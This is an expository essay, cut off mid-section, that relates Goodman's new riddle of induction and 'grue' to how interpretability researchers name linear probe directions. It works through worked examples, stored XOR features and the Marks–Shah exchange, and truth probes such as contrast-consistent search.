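# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the interpretation of probe directions

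## Goodman's riddle and the reading of probe directions

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the new riddle of induction, a problem in the philosophy of science, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as concluding that all emeralds are green after seeing only green ones. Goodman pointed out that the same observations fit infinitely many other generalisations, which match the familiar one for every emerald examined so far but differ from it for the rest. The riddle is why we accept the familiar generalisation and reject the others.

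Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, face the same problem when they name what they find. A researcher labels some pictures "red" and others "not red", runs them through a network, and finds a pattern in the network's internal numbers that sorts the pictures correctly. The researcher then writes that the pattern "detects red". This claim generalises from the examined pictures to unexamined ones, and other generalisations fit the examined pictures just as well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) had already suggested, more broadly, that machine learning researchers face foundational questions like Goodman's.

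### How anything comes to confirm anything

In the 1940s Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and a few others tried to write down rules for induction that work whatever the subject matter, as logicians had done for deduction. A natural first rule is that every F that is G lends some support to "All Fs are G". For example, a green emerald supports "All emeralds are green".

The rule causes problems even with ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry compares two inferences of the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in this room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are. Goodman called statements like the one about copper "lawlike". Their instances confirm them, and they also apply to cases that never arise, such as what would happen if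 this spoon were copper: it would conduct. The statement about third sons doesn't extend this way, because even if it were true, we wouldn't conclude that another man would have been a third son if he had walked into the room.

One might hope to deal with the third sons by excluding statements about particular rooms, places or dates. Goodman's next example was meant to show how little that achieves. Choose some time *t*, and suppose that every emerald examined before *t* has been green. Now introduce a new predicate:

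> *x* is **grue** if and only if either someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones people examine first happen to be green, and any others are blue.

At time *t*, a gemmologist's notebook records each emerald examined so far as green. Since all of these emeralds were examined before *t*, they are also grue, and a second notebook that recorded each one as "grue" would be just as accurate. By the rule about instances, the first notebook supports "All emeralds are green" exactly as much as the second supports "All emeralds are grue". But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald dug up after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be grue, which for an emerald first examined after *t* means blue. The same rule applied to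 the same evidence therefore supports contradictory predictions.

Any other property could replace blue in the construction, so the notebook supports any prediction about unexamined emeralds. It also supports predictions about other things. Goodman let "emerose" apply to emeralds that people examine before *t* and to roses that they examine later. Every emerose examined so far has been grue, so by the rule all emeroses are grue, and the roses we examine after *t* will be blue. Goodman concluded that without some further criterion for which predicates may be used in such inferences, anything confirms anything.

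Goodman's first version of the puzzle, in *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), is in some ways closer to the interpretability case. He imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day, the end of the war in Europe. Every marble is red, and we expect the hundredth to be red too. Let "S" mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All ninety-nine marbles are also S, but we don't expect the hundredth to be S, which would mean it wasn't red.

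Goodman then removed the date. He numbered the marbles only to tell them apart and defined "S" as "red and not marble 100, or not red and marble 100". The puzzle remains, so it doesn't depend on time. It requires only a condition that all the examined cases meet and some unexamined case does not.

### What Goodman was not asking

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that no one can show, without circular reasoning, that the unobserved will resemble the observed. Goodman used grue to make a different point, though readers often take it for a colourful restatement of Hume's.

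Goodman thought that Hume's demand for a guarantee was misplaced, because deduction could not meet it either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his view, we justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we justify the rule by its fit with the deductions we already accept. When the two conflict, we give up the inference or amend the rule until they agree. Goodman held that induction neither has nor needs a firmer justification than this. We still have to work out the rules of our inductive practice, and grue makes this difficult because the obvious rule licenses inferences that nobody accepts.

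Goodman's riddle would remain even if Hume's problem were solved. Suppose an oracle guarantees that the future will resemble the past. The emeralds observed so far have all been both green and grue, so we can't use the guarantee to predict which regularity will continue until we know which resemblances count. Goodman called extending a regularity from observed cases to unobserved ones *projecting* it. A predicate is *projectible* if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases, and Goodman asked which predicates are projectible. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) also stresses the distinction between the two problems. On its account, we might well have to live without justified expectations about the future, but the new riddle concerns how science tells projectible statements from the rest, and an answer that dealt only with the word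 "grue" would not solve it.

For neural networks the distinction is quite sharp. Once training has ended and the network's internal settings are fixed, the same picture gives nearly the same internal numbers tomorrow as today, so Hume's worry hardly arises. Goodman's problem remains, because the researcher still has to decide which of the many descriptions that fit the examined pictures to extend to unexamined ones.

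### "Green" as the odd one out

The usual first objection to "grue" is that, unlike "green", it is defined by a disjunction (two conditions joined by "or") and mentions a time. Carnap similarly proposed in 1947 that projectible predicates are purely qualitative, while the definitions of non-projectible ones refer to particular places or times.

Goodman's answer needs one more predicate, a partner for grue:

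> *x* is **bleen** if and only if either someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue, or no one examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green.

The two pairs of words then carve up the same things like this:

| | Someone examines it before *t* | No one examines it before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Green thing** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue thing** | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a definition of our word "green". We would have to tell them that a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or no one examines it before *t* and it is bleen. To them, "green" would be the disjunctive term that refers to a time. Speakers of either language can define the other's terms using definitions of the same form. Whether a predicate is disjunctive or time-bound therefore depends on which vocabulary we treat as basic, and anyone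 who appeals to these features presupposes that we have already picked the right one.

This symmetry argument shows only that we can't find the difference between green and grue in the grammar or definitions of the words. Goodman never suggested that grue is as good a predicate as green. In the 1946 note he takes it as obvious which of the two we project, and his own solution favours the predicates that people have projected most in the past. Others reply that green things really resemble one another and grue things don't, whatever vocabulary anyone treats as basic.

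*A Query on Confirmation* gives a second example, which shows how a prediction's degree of confirmation can depend on vocabulary. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, anyone would confidently expect the next three balls to be non-red, non-red and red. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had a theory that assigned each prediction a degree of confirmation between 0 and 1. If we record the tosses singly, their theory multiplies the observed frequencies, 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, and the prediction gets 4/27, or about 0.15. If we record the same tosses in threes, using a predicate that means "two non-red balls and then a red one", all thirty-two triples satisfy it, and the same prediction gets 1.

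Leaving less out does not by itself make the second description better. Suppose the ninety-six balls had come in no order. A predicate for that exact sequence would fit all of the evidence, and the theory would then give degree 1 to the prediction that the next ninety-six balls will repeat it. And if the record includes every detail, even the date of each toss, no future toss can match it.

Hilary Putnam drew the general moral in a foreword to the book's fourth edition (1983) that the validity of an inductive inference does not depend on its logical form. In deduction the form is enough, so from "All Fs are G" and "this is F" we may conclude "this is G", whatever F and G are. But the inductive step from "every F so far has been G" to "the next F will be G" is reasonable if G is "green" and silly if G is "grue". So somebody has to choose the predicates, and the observations alone don't settle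 the choice.

### Activations, probes and directions

A neural network does arithmetic in layers, each of which takes in numbers and passes on new ones. The list of numbers that one layer computes for one input is an *activation*. (Image and language models usually compute one such list for each patch of a picture or each piece of a text, and researchers either pick one or combine several.) An activation with three numbers is a point in three-dimensional space, and a longer one is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined three image-and-text models whose activations each had between 3,584 and 4,096 numbers.

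A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace the idea to neuroscience, where researchers trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity. By their definition, the features a probe predicts are defined independently of the system under study, so the label "red", for example, comes from the researcher. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks' activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

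Most probes are linear. A linear probe consists of a list of weights **w**, one for each number in the activation **a**, and a constant *b*. Its score is

> score = **w** · **a** + *b*,

which means: multiply each number in the activation by its weight, add up the results, and add *b*. A positive score counts as "red" and a negative one as "not red".

Take an invented network whose activations have just three numbers, and suppose that training has produced the weights **w** = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant *b* = −1. For a photograph of a tomato the activation is (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), and the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2. Here are six photographs, all of them taken in daylight, that played no part in the training:

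| Photograph | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | red | (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 |
| Fire engine | red | (1.2, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Brick | red | (1.0, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| Traffic cone | not red | (1.1, 1.0, 0.6) | 0.5 |
| Lawn | not red | (0.6, 0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 |
| Lime | not red | (0.5, 1.5, 1.0) | −1.0 |

The points where the score is zero form a flat surface, the boundary between "red" and "not red". The weights **w** point at right angles to this surface, and the line along which they point is the *probe direction*. Moving an activation along this line changes the score, but moving it at right angles to the line does not. For example, if the tomato's activation were (2.5, 2.5, 1.0), the score would still be 2. The probe thus reduces the whole activation to one number and ignores all other differences between activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM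 Activations* (2026) uses directions this way. To check a new text for a concept, it projects the text's activations onto the directions it has found and compares the resulting score with a threshold.

A training procedure usually finds such a direction by adjusting **w** and *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method subtracts one average activation from another. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of whether a language model's answer is correct, subtracts the mean activation over failing attempts from the mean over passing ones.

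The probe is kept linear because a flexible enough classifier could do all the sorting itself. Ivanova and colleagues mention what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful classifier may be able to identify objects from the signals in an eye, but that wouldn't show that the eye recognises objects. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a good score suggests that the network has already done most of the sorting. The score is still only a rough guide to what later layers can use, since most of the steps between layers are not linear.

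A probe with thousands of weights can match its training labels by fitting incidental features of the training pictures. Researchers therefore set aside some labelled inputs, the *held-out set*, and test the probe on those. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors, divides its data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* does much the same in its follow-up experiments, and keeps all attempts at one problem in the same part so that no probe is tested on a problem from its training data.

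The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. The table has three red and three non-red photographs, which makes nine pairs of one red and one non-red. The red photograph scores higher in every pair except the brick and the traffic cone, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

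All of this is correlational. It tells us that scores and labels go together, and leaves open whether the network itself makes any use of the direction. To find that out, researchers perform an *intervention*: they change an activation along the direction, let the network carry on from the altered numbers, and observe how its output changes. Savietto and colleagues did this with colours. Write **r** and **u** for the directions they had found for red and for blue, each scaled to length 1. They replaced every activation **h** with

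> **h** − (**h** · **r**) **r** + (**h** · **r**) **u**.

This removes the activation's component along the red direction and adds a component of the same size along the blue direction. Given a photograph of a red rose, one of the models then wrote a fluent description of a blue rose.

How well this worked depended heavily on how the directions were obtained. Across 300 such swaps on sixty real photographs, directions built from average activations made the models name the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. Directions from trained probes did so in 61 per cent of cases in one model and 3.7 per cent in each of the other two. Savietto and colleagues suspect that those probes had learned to separate the training pictures in ways that had little to do with how the model handles colour. Two directions can therefore both be labelled "red" and have very different effects when someone intervenes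 on them.

### What "this direction detects red" asserts

Papers tend to move quickly from a probe's scores to a name for its direction. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) is unusually explicit about this step, saying that when the probe separates the examples effectively, "we take" its direction to point towards the concept. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) is more cautious. It trains separate probes on different categories of picture and compares their weights, reasoning that probes for one concept should point in similar directions. It finds enough agreement to conclude that the probes capture the underlying concept "to some extent", and notes that its pictures are only stand-ins for that concept.

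The same sentence can make two different claims. One is that the network has learned to represent redness. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes a successful linear probe as the standard test of such claims. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that the test is too easy to pass. In their simulation, a linear probe could recover the two quantities underlying the inputs almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about a hundred units wide. A good probe score is weak evidence of learning if an untrained network can produce it too.

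The other claim is about content, and Goodman's riddle applies to it. A *content hypothesis* is a claim about what a direction detects, including on inputs that nobody has checked. The evidence for it is a *labelled sample*, the finite set of labelled inputs on which someone fitted or tested the direction. In the invented example, the red photograph scored higher than the non-red one in eight of the nine test pairs. If the six photographs were drawn at random from a larger collection, there is decent statistical reason to expect similar results on the rest of that collection, and there would be better reason with six hundred. Held-out sets are meant to justify this inference, and they do it well.

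"Detects red" goes further, because it also covers red things at night, under neon light, in fog and in oil paintings. If the collection has no such pictures, the held-out set has none either, however large it is. Those inputs are *off-sample*, and the researcher is relying on the word "red" to extend the finding to them. All six photographs in the table were taken by day. A researcher who writes that the direction detects red is predicting a high score for a red car under a street lamp, but the six scores are equally consistent with a low one.

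## How rivals to "detects red" are constructed

A *rival* to "detects red" is another content hypothesis that agrees with it on the whole labelled sample and disagrees with it off-sample. Goodman's argument about emeralds carries over to probe directions like this:

1. The evidence that a direction detects red is a labelled sample on which its scores match the labels.
2. Many other predicates agree with "red" on every input in the sample and disagree with it elsewhere.
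3. When two predicates agree on every input in the sample, the sample supports both equally.
4. So the sample supports "detects red" no more than it supports these rivals, and anyone who prefers "red" needs a further reason.

### Objections to each step

Few researchers would accept the first step as it stands, because they usually know much more than the labels, such as what pictures the network trained on or how its output changes when someone intervenes on the direction. This extra knowledge is the further reason that the conclusion requires, but it still has to be good enough to rule out the rivals. The step also doesn't matter for networks with very few possible inputs. If a network takes only pairs of digits, a researcher can check all hundred pairs, leaving no inputs outside the sample.

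The second step is to count the predicates that fit the sample. Suppose that N inputs are possible and a researcher has labelled n of them. A predicate that fits must match the labels on those n inputs, but it can be true or false of each of the other N − n, so 2^(N−n) yes/no predicates fit. With ten photographs and labels for six of them, there are 2^4 = 16, namely "red" and fifteen rivals. In realistic cases, N is far larger. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels if each pixel is black or white, so a million labels would leave almost all of them unlabelled. In the ten-photograph example, eight of the sixteen predicates apply to any given unlabelled photograph, so the count doesn't favour either answer for it.

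Most of these predicates are arbitrary lists that nobody could put into words, and a linear probe can match some of them, but not all. If four activations lie at the corners of a square, a straight line can sort them into two groups in only 14 of the 16 possible ways, because it can't separate one pair of diagonal corners from the other. For ten activations in the three-dimensional space of the invented network, a flat boundary can produce at most 260 of the 1,024 possible sortings.

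Linearity excludes much less when activations have thousands of dimensions, as real ones do. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 4,097 points into two groups in every possible way, as long as the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Suppose we have 4,000 labelled day photographs and 97 unlabelled night ones. For every way of sorting the night photographs, there is then a linear probe that sorts them that way and fits all 4,000 labels.

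A Bayesian will say about the third step that we never start by treating the hypotheses as equally probable. Suppose we think beforehand that "red" is a thousand times as probable as some rival. Both hypotheses predict every label in the sample, so the sample multiplies the odds by 1, and "red" stays a thousand times as probable. This is reasonable, but it grants the conclusion, because the preference for "red" came from the prior odds, which we still need to justify.

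A better objection to this step, from statisticians, is that random sampling rules out many rivals. If a rival differs from "red" on a tenth of the pictures in a collection, the chance that fifty randomly drawn pictures include none of those is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. This leaves mainly the rivals that differ from "red" only outside the collection.

### Colour and light

It's easiest to see how a direction could match such a rival in a network that stores just two things about each picture. Let *c* stand for colour, with +1 for red and −1 for green, and let *l* stand for light, with +1 for night and −1 for day. Every picture in the sample is a day picture. A linear probe can compute the score

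> *c* + *a*·*l* + *a*

for any number *a*. By day, *l* is −1, so the two terms with *a* cancel and the score is simply *c*. The fit is perfect whatever *a* is. At night *l* is +1 and the score becomes *c* + 2*a*. Here are the scores for three values of *a*, with one more score in the last row:

| Score | Red, day | Green, day | Red, night | Green, night | What a positive score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
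| *c* (*a* = 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | red |
| *c* + *l* + 1 (*a* = 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | red or night |
| *c* − *l* − 1 (*a* = −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | red and day |
| −*c*·*l* | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | red by day, green at night |

A researcher with only day pictures sees the two "day" columns, which are the same in every row.

As long as *a* lies between −1/2 and 1/2, red pictures score above zero at night and green ones below. Outside that range, the probe misclassifies some night pictures, but AUROC alone may not reveal this. Changing *a* shifts all night scores by the same amount, so red night pictures still rank above green ones, and the AUROC among night pictures is 1. We can detect the error only by comparing night pictures with day pictures or by checking which side of zero the night scores fall on.

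The last row of the table is the *day-night rival*, "red in a daylight scene, green in a night scene". It's the closest analogue of grue, and no weighted sum of *c* and *l* can produce it. Suppose the score were *p*·*c* + *q*·*l* + *r*. Red day pictures and green night pictures would both have to score above zero, and their scores add up to 2*r*, so *r* would have to be positive. But green day pictures and red night pictures would both have to score below zero, and their scores also add up to 2*r*, so *r* would also have to be negative.

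The day-night rival is an *exclusive-or*, or XOR, because it applies when exactly one of "red" and "night" does. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) checked numerically that linear probes fail on XOR. They mapped two yes/no inputs into a 64-dimensional space, using a random linear map plus a constant shift, and trained probes to tell whether the inputs were equal, which is XOR with the answers swapped. A linear probe scored 50.1 per cent, about chance, while a probe that could also multiply the activation's numbers together scored 100 per cent.

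A linear probe can match the day-night rival if the network already computes the product *c*·*l* and stores it along a separate direction. Reading that direction with its sign reversed gives −*c*·*l*. This equals *c* by day, so the probe fits the sample perfectly, but it equals −*c* at night, so every answer is wrong.

### One direction or many

The table describes two situations that are easy to confuse. In one, the researcher already has a direction and its weights. The weights determine its score for every possible picture, but the researcher doesn't know which row of the table describes it. Many descriptions fit what the researcher has seen so far, and running a night picture through the network would rule some of them out.

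In the other situation, nobody has picked a direction yet. The training procedure has to choose one, and the labels don't determine which. In general, we can add to the weights any vector at right angles to all the sampled activations without changing a single score on the sample. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 1,000 labelled pictures, there are at least 3,096 independent ways of doing this. The procedure will also happily mix the candidates. The mixture

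> (1 − *k*)·*c* + *k*·(−*c*·*l*)

equals *c* by day for every *k*, and (1 − 2*k*)·*c* at night. When *k* is 1/2, the score at night is zero for red and green alike.

Here the tie-breaking rule in the training procedure, often a penalty on large weights, determines the probe's output on night pictures, whether or not anyone considered such pictures when choosing the rule. The researcher then has one particular direction and must work out how to describe it.

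### Do language models store exclusive-ors?

The day-night rival is more than a curiosity because networks can store products like *c*·*l*. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that language models often store them without a good reason, although he had set out to show that they don't.

The question arose in a discussion with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Shah and colleagues had tested a method for detecting truth directions without labels, and found that irrelevant words in the prompt could mislead it. Shah's explanation required the model to store the XOR of two simple features of the prompt, *a* and *b*, along a separate direction. A model might do this because a linear readout can compute any yes/no function of *a* and *b* when *a*, *b* and their XOR are stored along three directions. Marks found the idea very hard to believe, partly because it seemed to imply that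 linear probes should fail much more often than they do.

Marks used short statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Each statement had three yes/no properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

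The probes for the XORs reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even for "begins with Alice XOR contains not", which has no obvious use. A probe that reads "or" instead of XOR would get only 75 per cent, since the two agree in three of the four combinations. Marks then split the statements into those with and without "not", and subtracted each group's average activation from the statements in it. A linear probe could no longer tell whether a statement contained "not", but it could still read the XORs. The results also held when the names came at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

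In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still read the name and the "not", but they did no better than 75 per cent on the XOR of the two, so training played some part in making the XOR readable. These results only show what a probe can read, and Marks noted that the model might not use these directions.

Other people's attempts gave more mixed results. One reader tried the XOR of the Alice/Bob prefix and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in another model. Probes for the separate properties scored above 90 per cent, but those for the XOR reached at most 75. Another reader found that a much smaller model, Pythia-70m, beat 75 per cent only in its last layer. These were quick, informal checks, but they count against the strong claim that models store the XOR of *any* two properties they store. That claim also can't be true in full generality, because it would apply to XORs of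 XORs as well. A third reader used a theorem of Forster's to show that storing every XOR of *k* independent properties takes at least 2^(*k*/2) numbers. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 numbers per activation, too few for 25 properties.

### What stored XORs would do to a probe

Marks concluded from the experiments that isolating truth with a probe would need training data that vary in every property the model stores. Suppose we train a truth probe only on statements about geography. The subject never varies, so it can't be correlated with truth, and we would normally ignore it. But if the model also stores "true XOR about geography", that direction fits the labels as well as truth does, and the probe will pick up some of it.

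Shah replied that the model probably stores the XOR much more faintly than the basic properties, and that the probe would then be fine. We can check this in the colour example. Suppose the network stores colour with strength *S* and the day-night rival with strength *T*, along two directions at right angles. A picture's activation then has the components *S*·*c* and −*T*·*c*·*l*. Build a probe direction by subtracting the average activation of the green day pictures from that of the red day pictures. Its components are 2*S* and 2*T*. Leaving out the factor of 2, the probe's score is

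> *S*·(*S*·*c*) + *T*·(−*T*·*c*·*l*) = (*S*² − *T*²·*l*)·*c*.

This score is (*S*² + *T*²)·*c* by day and (*S*² − *T*²)·*c* at night. If the two strengths are equal, the night score is zero and the probe does no better than chance, as Marks feared. If colour is twice as strong as the product, the night score is three fifths of the day score and every answer is still right, though noisy activations would cause some mistakes. If the product is stronger than colour, every night answer is wrong.

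Marks's data give Shah some support. The name and the "not" lined up with the first and third principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them), while their XOR began to appear only around the sixth. A truth probe that Marks trained on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" statements, even though the XOR of truth and name was readable. But probes trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to statements with it.

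By the end, Shah and Marks largely agreed about what to expect but disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah saw an ordinary spurious correlation, because *c* and −*c*·*l* are perfectly correlated in all-day training data. Marks agreed but thought this kind was much harder to deal with. We can balance the data for a handful of suspicious properties, but hardly for every yes/no function of every property. Shah seems right that a stored XOR usually does little harm when it's faint, but that doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know how faint it is.

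### Why the XORs might be there, and later tests

One explanation is that some combinations of properties are more useful to a model than others. Whether a negated sentence is true depends on whether it would be true without the "not", so it makes sense for a model to combine the presence of "not" with the truth of the sentence without it. It's much harder to think of a use for "Alice XOR not".

The other explanation is that XORs are by-products. Marks leaned towards a version in which the model computes many useful things that correlate slightly with "both *a* and *b*", and a probe adds up these weak correlations. One reader suggested that models compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, because the two computations share parts of the network. A systematic difference of this sort, however small, lets a linear probe read the XOR.

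In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found a by-product of this kind in a toy network. The network had 100 on/off inputs, three of them on at a time, and learned to compute "both on" for every pair of inputs. For any given pair, its neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on the two inputs. One weighted sum of the groups gives "both on", and others give the XOR or any other yes/no function of the pair. So learning to compute "both on" also makes the XOR readable. But reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading a single input, by the coefficients Newgas gives. Newgas thinks this explains why probes often generalise anyway.

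Newgas found much the same readout pattern with the first layer frozen at random values. This is in tension with Marks's shuffled model, where the XOR disappeared. Newgas's toy model and a large language model differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which result is the better guide to ordinary language models.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words rather than XORs in *Everyone Was Right*, but their results bear on the by-product explanation. They split the average activation for a word in a grammatical class, such as "walk" as a verb, into a part for the word, a part for the class and a remainder specific to the combination. With two words and two classes, this remainder is a product term like *c*·*l*. In six language models, it was almost absent at the input layer and grew to between 5 and 24 per cent of the total by the last layer.

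They also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no combination effects. On these, networks with a non-linear step still formed a detectable remainder in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The remainder was typically about half a per cent of the total. This fits the idea that products arise by accident and stay weak, at least when the training data doesn't favour them.

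The clearest case of a strong product direction involves truth and negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described each statement's activation as

> topic average + τ·**t_G** + τ·*p*·**t_P**,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction **t_P** therefore carries the product of truth and negation. Its AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, which is how the day-night rival would behave on day and night pictures. A probe trained on affirmative statements alone picks up a mixture of the two directions.

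To separate the directions, we need examples where the condition holds and examples where it doesn't. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. It finds the direction from false to true separately for the affirmative and the negated statements. The sum of the two is the general truth direction, and their difference is the product direction. We could do the same with red and green pictures taken by day and at night, but not with day pictures alone.

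The strength of the product can also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple affirmative statements had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions. The same kind of probe generalised well in the middle layers.

The product τ·*p* is an ordinary property. It is +1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false. "The city of Bhopal is not in India" is false and negated, so τ and *p* are both −1 and their product is +1, which matches the fact that Bhopal is in India. A model could well compute this product first, then multiply it by *p* to get the truth of the whole sentence. Truth and τ·*p* are each the product of the other and *p*, just as "green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other. Likewise for colour, if *r* is the day-night rival −*c*·*l*, then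 *c* is −*r*·*l*. So we can't dismiss a direction for carrying "only a product". We'd need to know which of the two properties the network stores more strongly, or which it uses.

### Why not just run more inputs?

Anyone with access to a network has an advantage over Goodman's gemmologist, who cannot look at an emerald that is still in the ground. They can run a night photograph through the network and read off the score. One red and one green photograph taken at night would be enough to distinguish all four rows of the table.

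Varied pictures also eliminate XOR rivals faster than Marks's worry suggests. Suppose that thirty yes/no conditions might matter, such as night, fog and neon light. We can make about a billion rivals by multiplying colour by different selections of these conditions. If the conditions vary independently across our test pictures, each picture rules out about half of the remaining rivals. After forty pictures, the chance that even one survives is below one in a thousand. But XORs are a small, structured subset of the possible rivals. A rival could also differ from "red" under just one combination of the thirty conditions, and we would have to test all of the roughly one billion combinations to exclude every rival of that kind. The forty pictures may also fail to rule out rivals that depend on a thirty-first condition that nobody thought to vary.

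The content hypothesis covers inputs that nobody will ever run. After *m* more labelled pictures, 2^(N−n−m) predicates still fit, and for any realistic kind of input this number is still enormous. We can't run and label every possible picture, and if we could, we would hardly need the hypothesis, because people want to know that a direction detects red so that they can rely on its score for a new picture without checking the picture themselves.

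Running a picture through the model gives us only the score. Someone still has to decide whether a white car under a red neon sign counts as red before its score can be evidence for or against "detects red".

### Noisy detectors and mixed directions

A direction can fail to track red without being grue-like. In the earlier table, the traffic cone scores higher than the brick, which looks like ordinary noise. A noisy detector makes mistakes on the same kinds of pictures as those in the sample, so we could learn a lot about it from a thousand more day pictures. Those pictures wouldn't help us detect the day-night rival, but a couple of night pictures could.

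Some directions respond to several unrelated things, such as red objects and pages of French text. If the sample contains no French, "red or French text" also counts as a rival to "red" in the sense used here. "Red or night" in the table is a similar case. With these directions, red pages of French text still score higher than other pages of French text, and red night pictures higher than other night pictures. But with the day-night rival, redness *lowers* the score at night. We can see the difference by computing the AUROC for red against green on night pictures alone. In the noise-free example, it is 1 for "red or night" and 0 for the day-night rival. A detector that is equally noisy by day and at night would have about the same AUROC on day and night pictures.

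## Rival readings found in truth and lie probes

A language model can write something false even though its activations contain the right answer. A probe for truth might catch this, so researchers have built many such probes and tested them on unusual inputs. Quite a few tracked something other than truth, such as a character's opinion or whether an answer obeyed an instruction.

### A search for truth without labels

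Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to identify a model's knowledge even where people can't supply correct labels. They therefore looked for a property that truth shares with few other features. "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear question, so a probe using a direction that tracks truth should classify one answer as true and the other as false.

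Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, answers each question both ways. This gives pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From each text's activation, it subtracts the average activation of all texts with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, the supposed probability that the text is true. Call the two numbers *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

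> [*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, favours probes that give one of the two texts a probability near zero. Suppose a probe gives the cats question 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have a total of 0.25.

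The loss uses no labels and doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping the two numbers for every question leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels.

Across ten datasets, the method got 71.2 per cent of answers right on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. In one test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This counts against one rival reading, that the probe detects whatever the model is about to say.

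### Two theorems about the loss

Irrelevant words could mislead contrast-consistent search, the method discussed in Shah and Marks's exchange about exclusive-ors. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports these results and proves two theorems about the method's loss.

The first theorem shows that any yes/no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, defines a probe with the minimum loss. The probe gives *p*(yes) = 1 and *p*(no) = 0 for every question with the property, and the reverse for all the others. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. For *n* questions there are 2^*n* such probes, and the one that answers every question correctly has the same loss as the rest.

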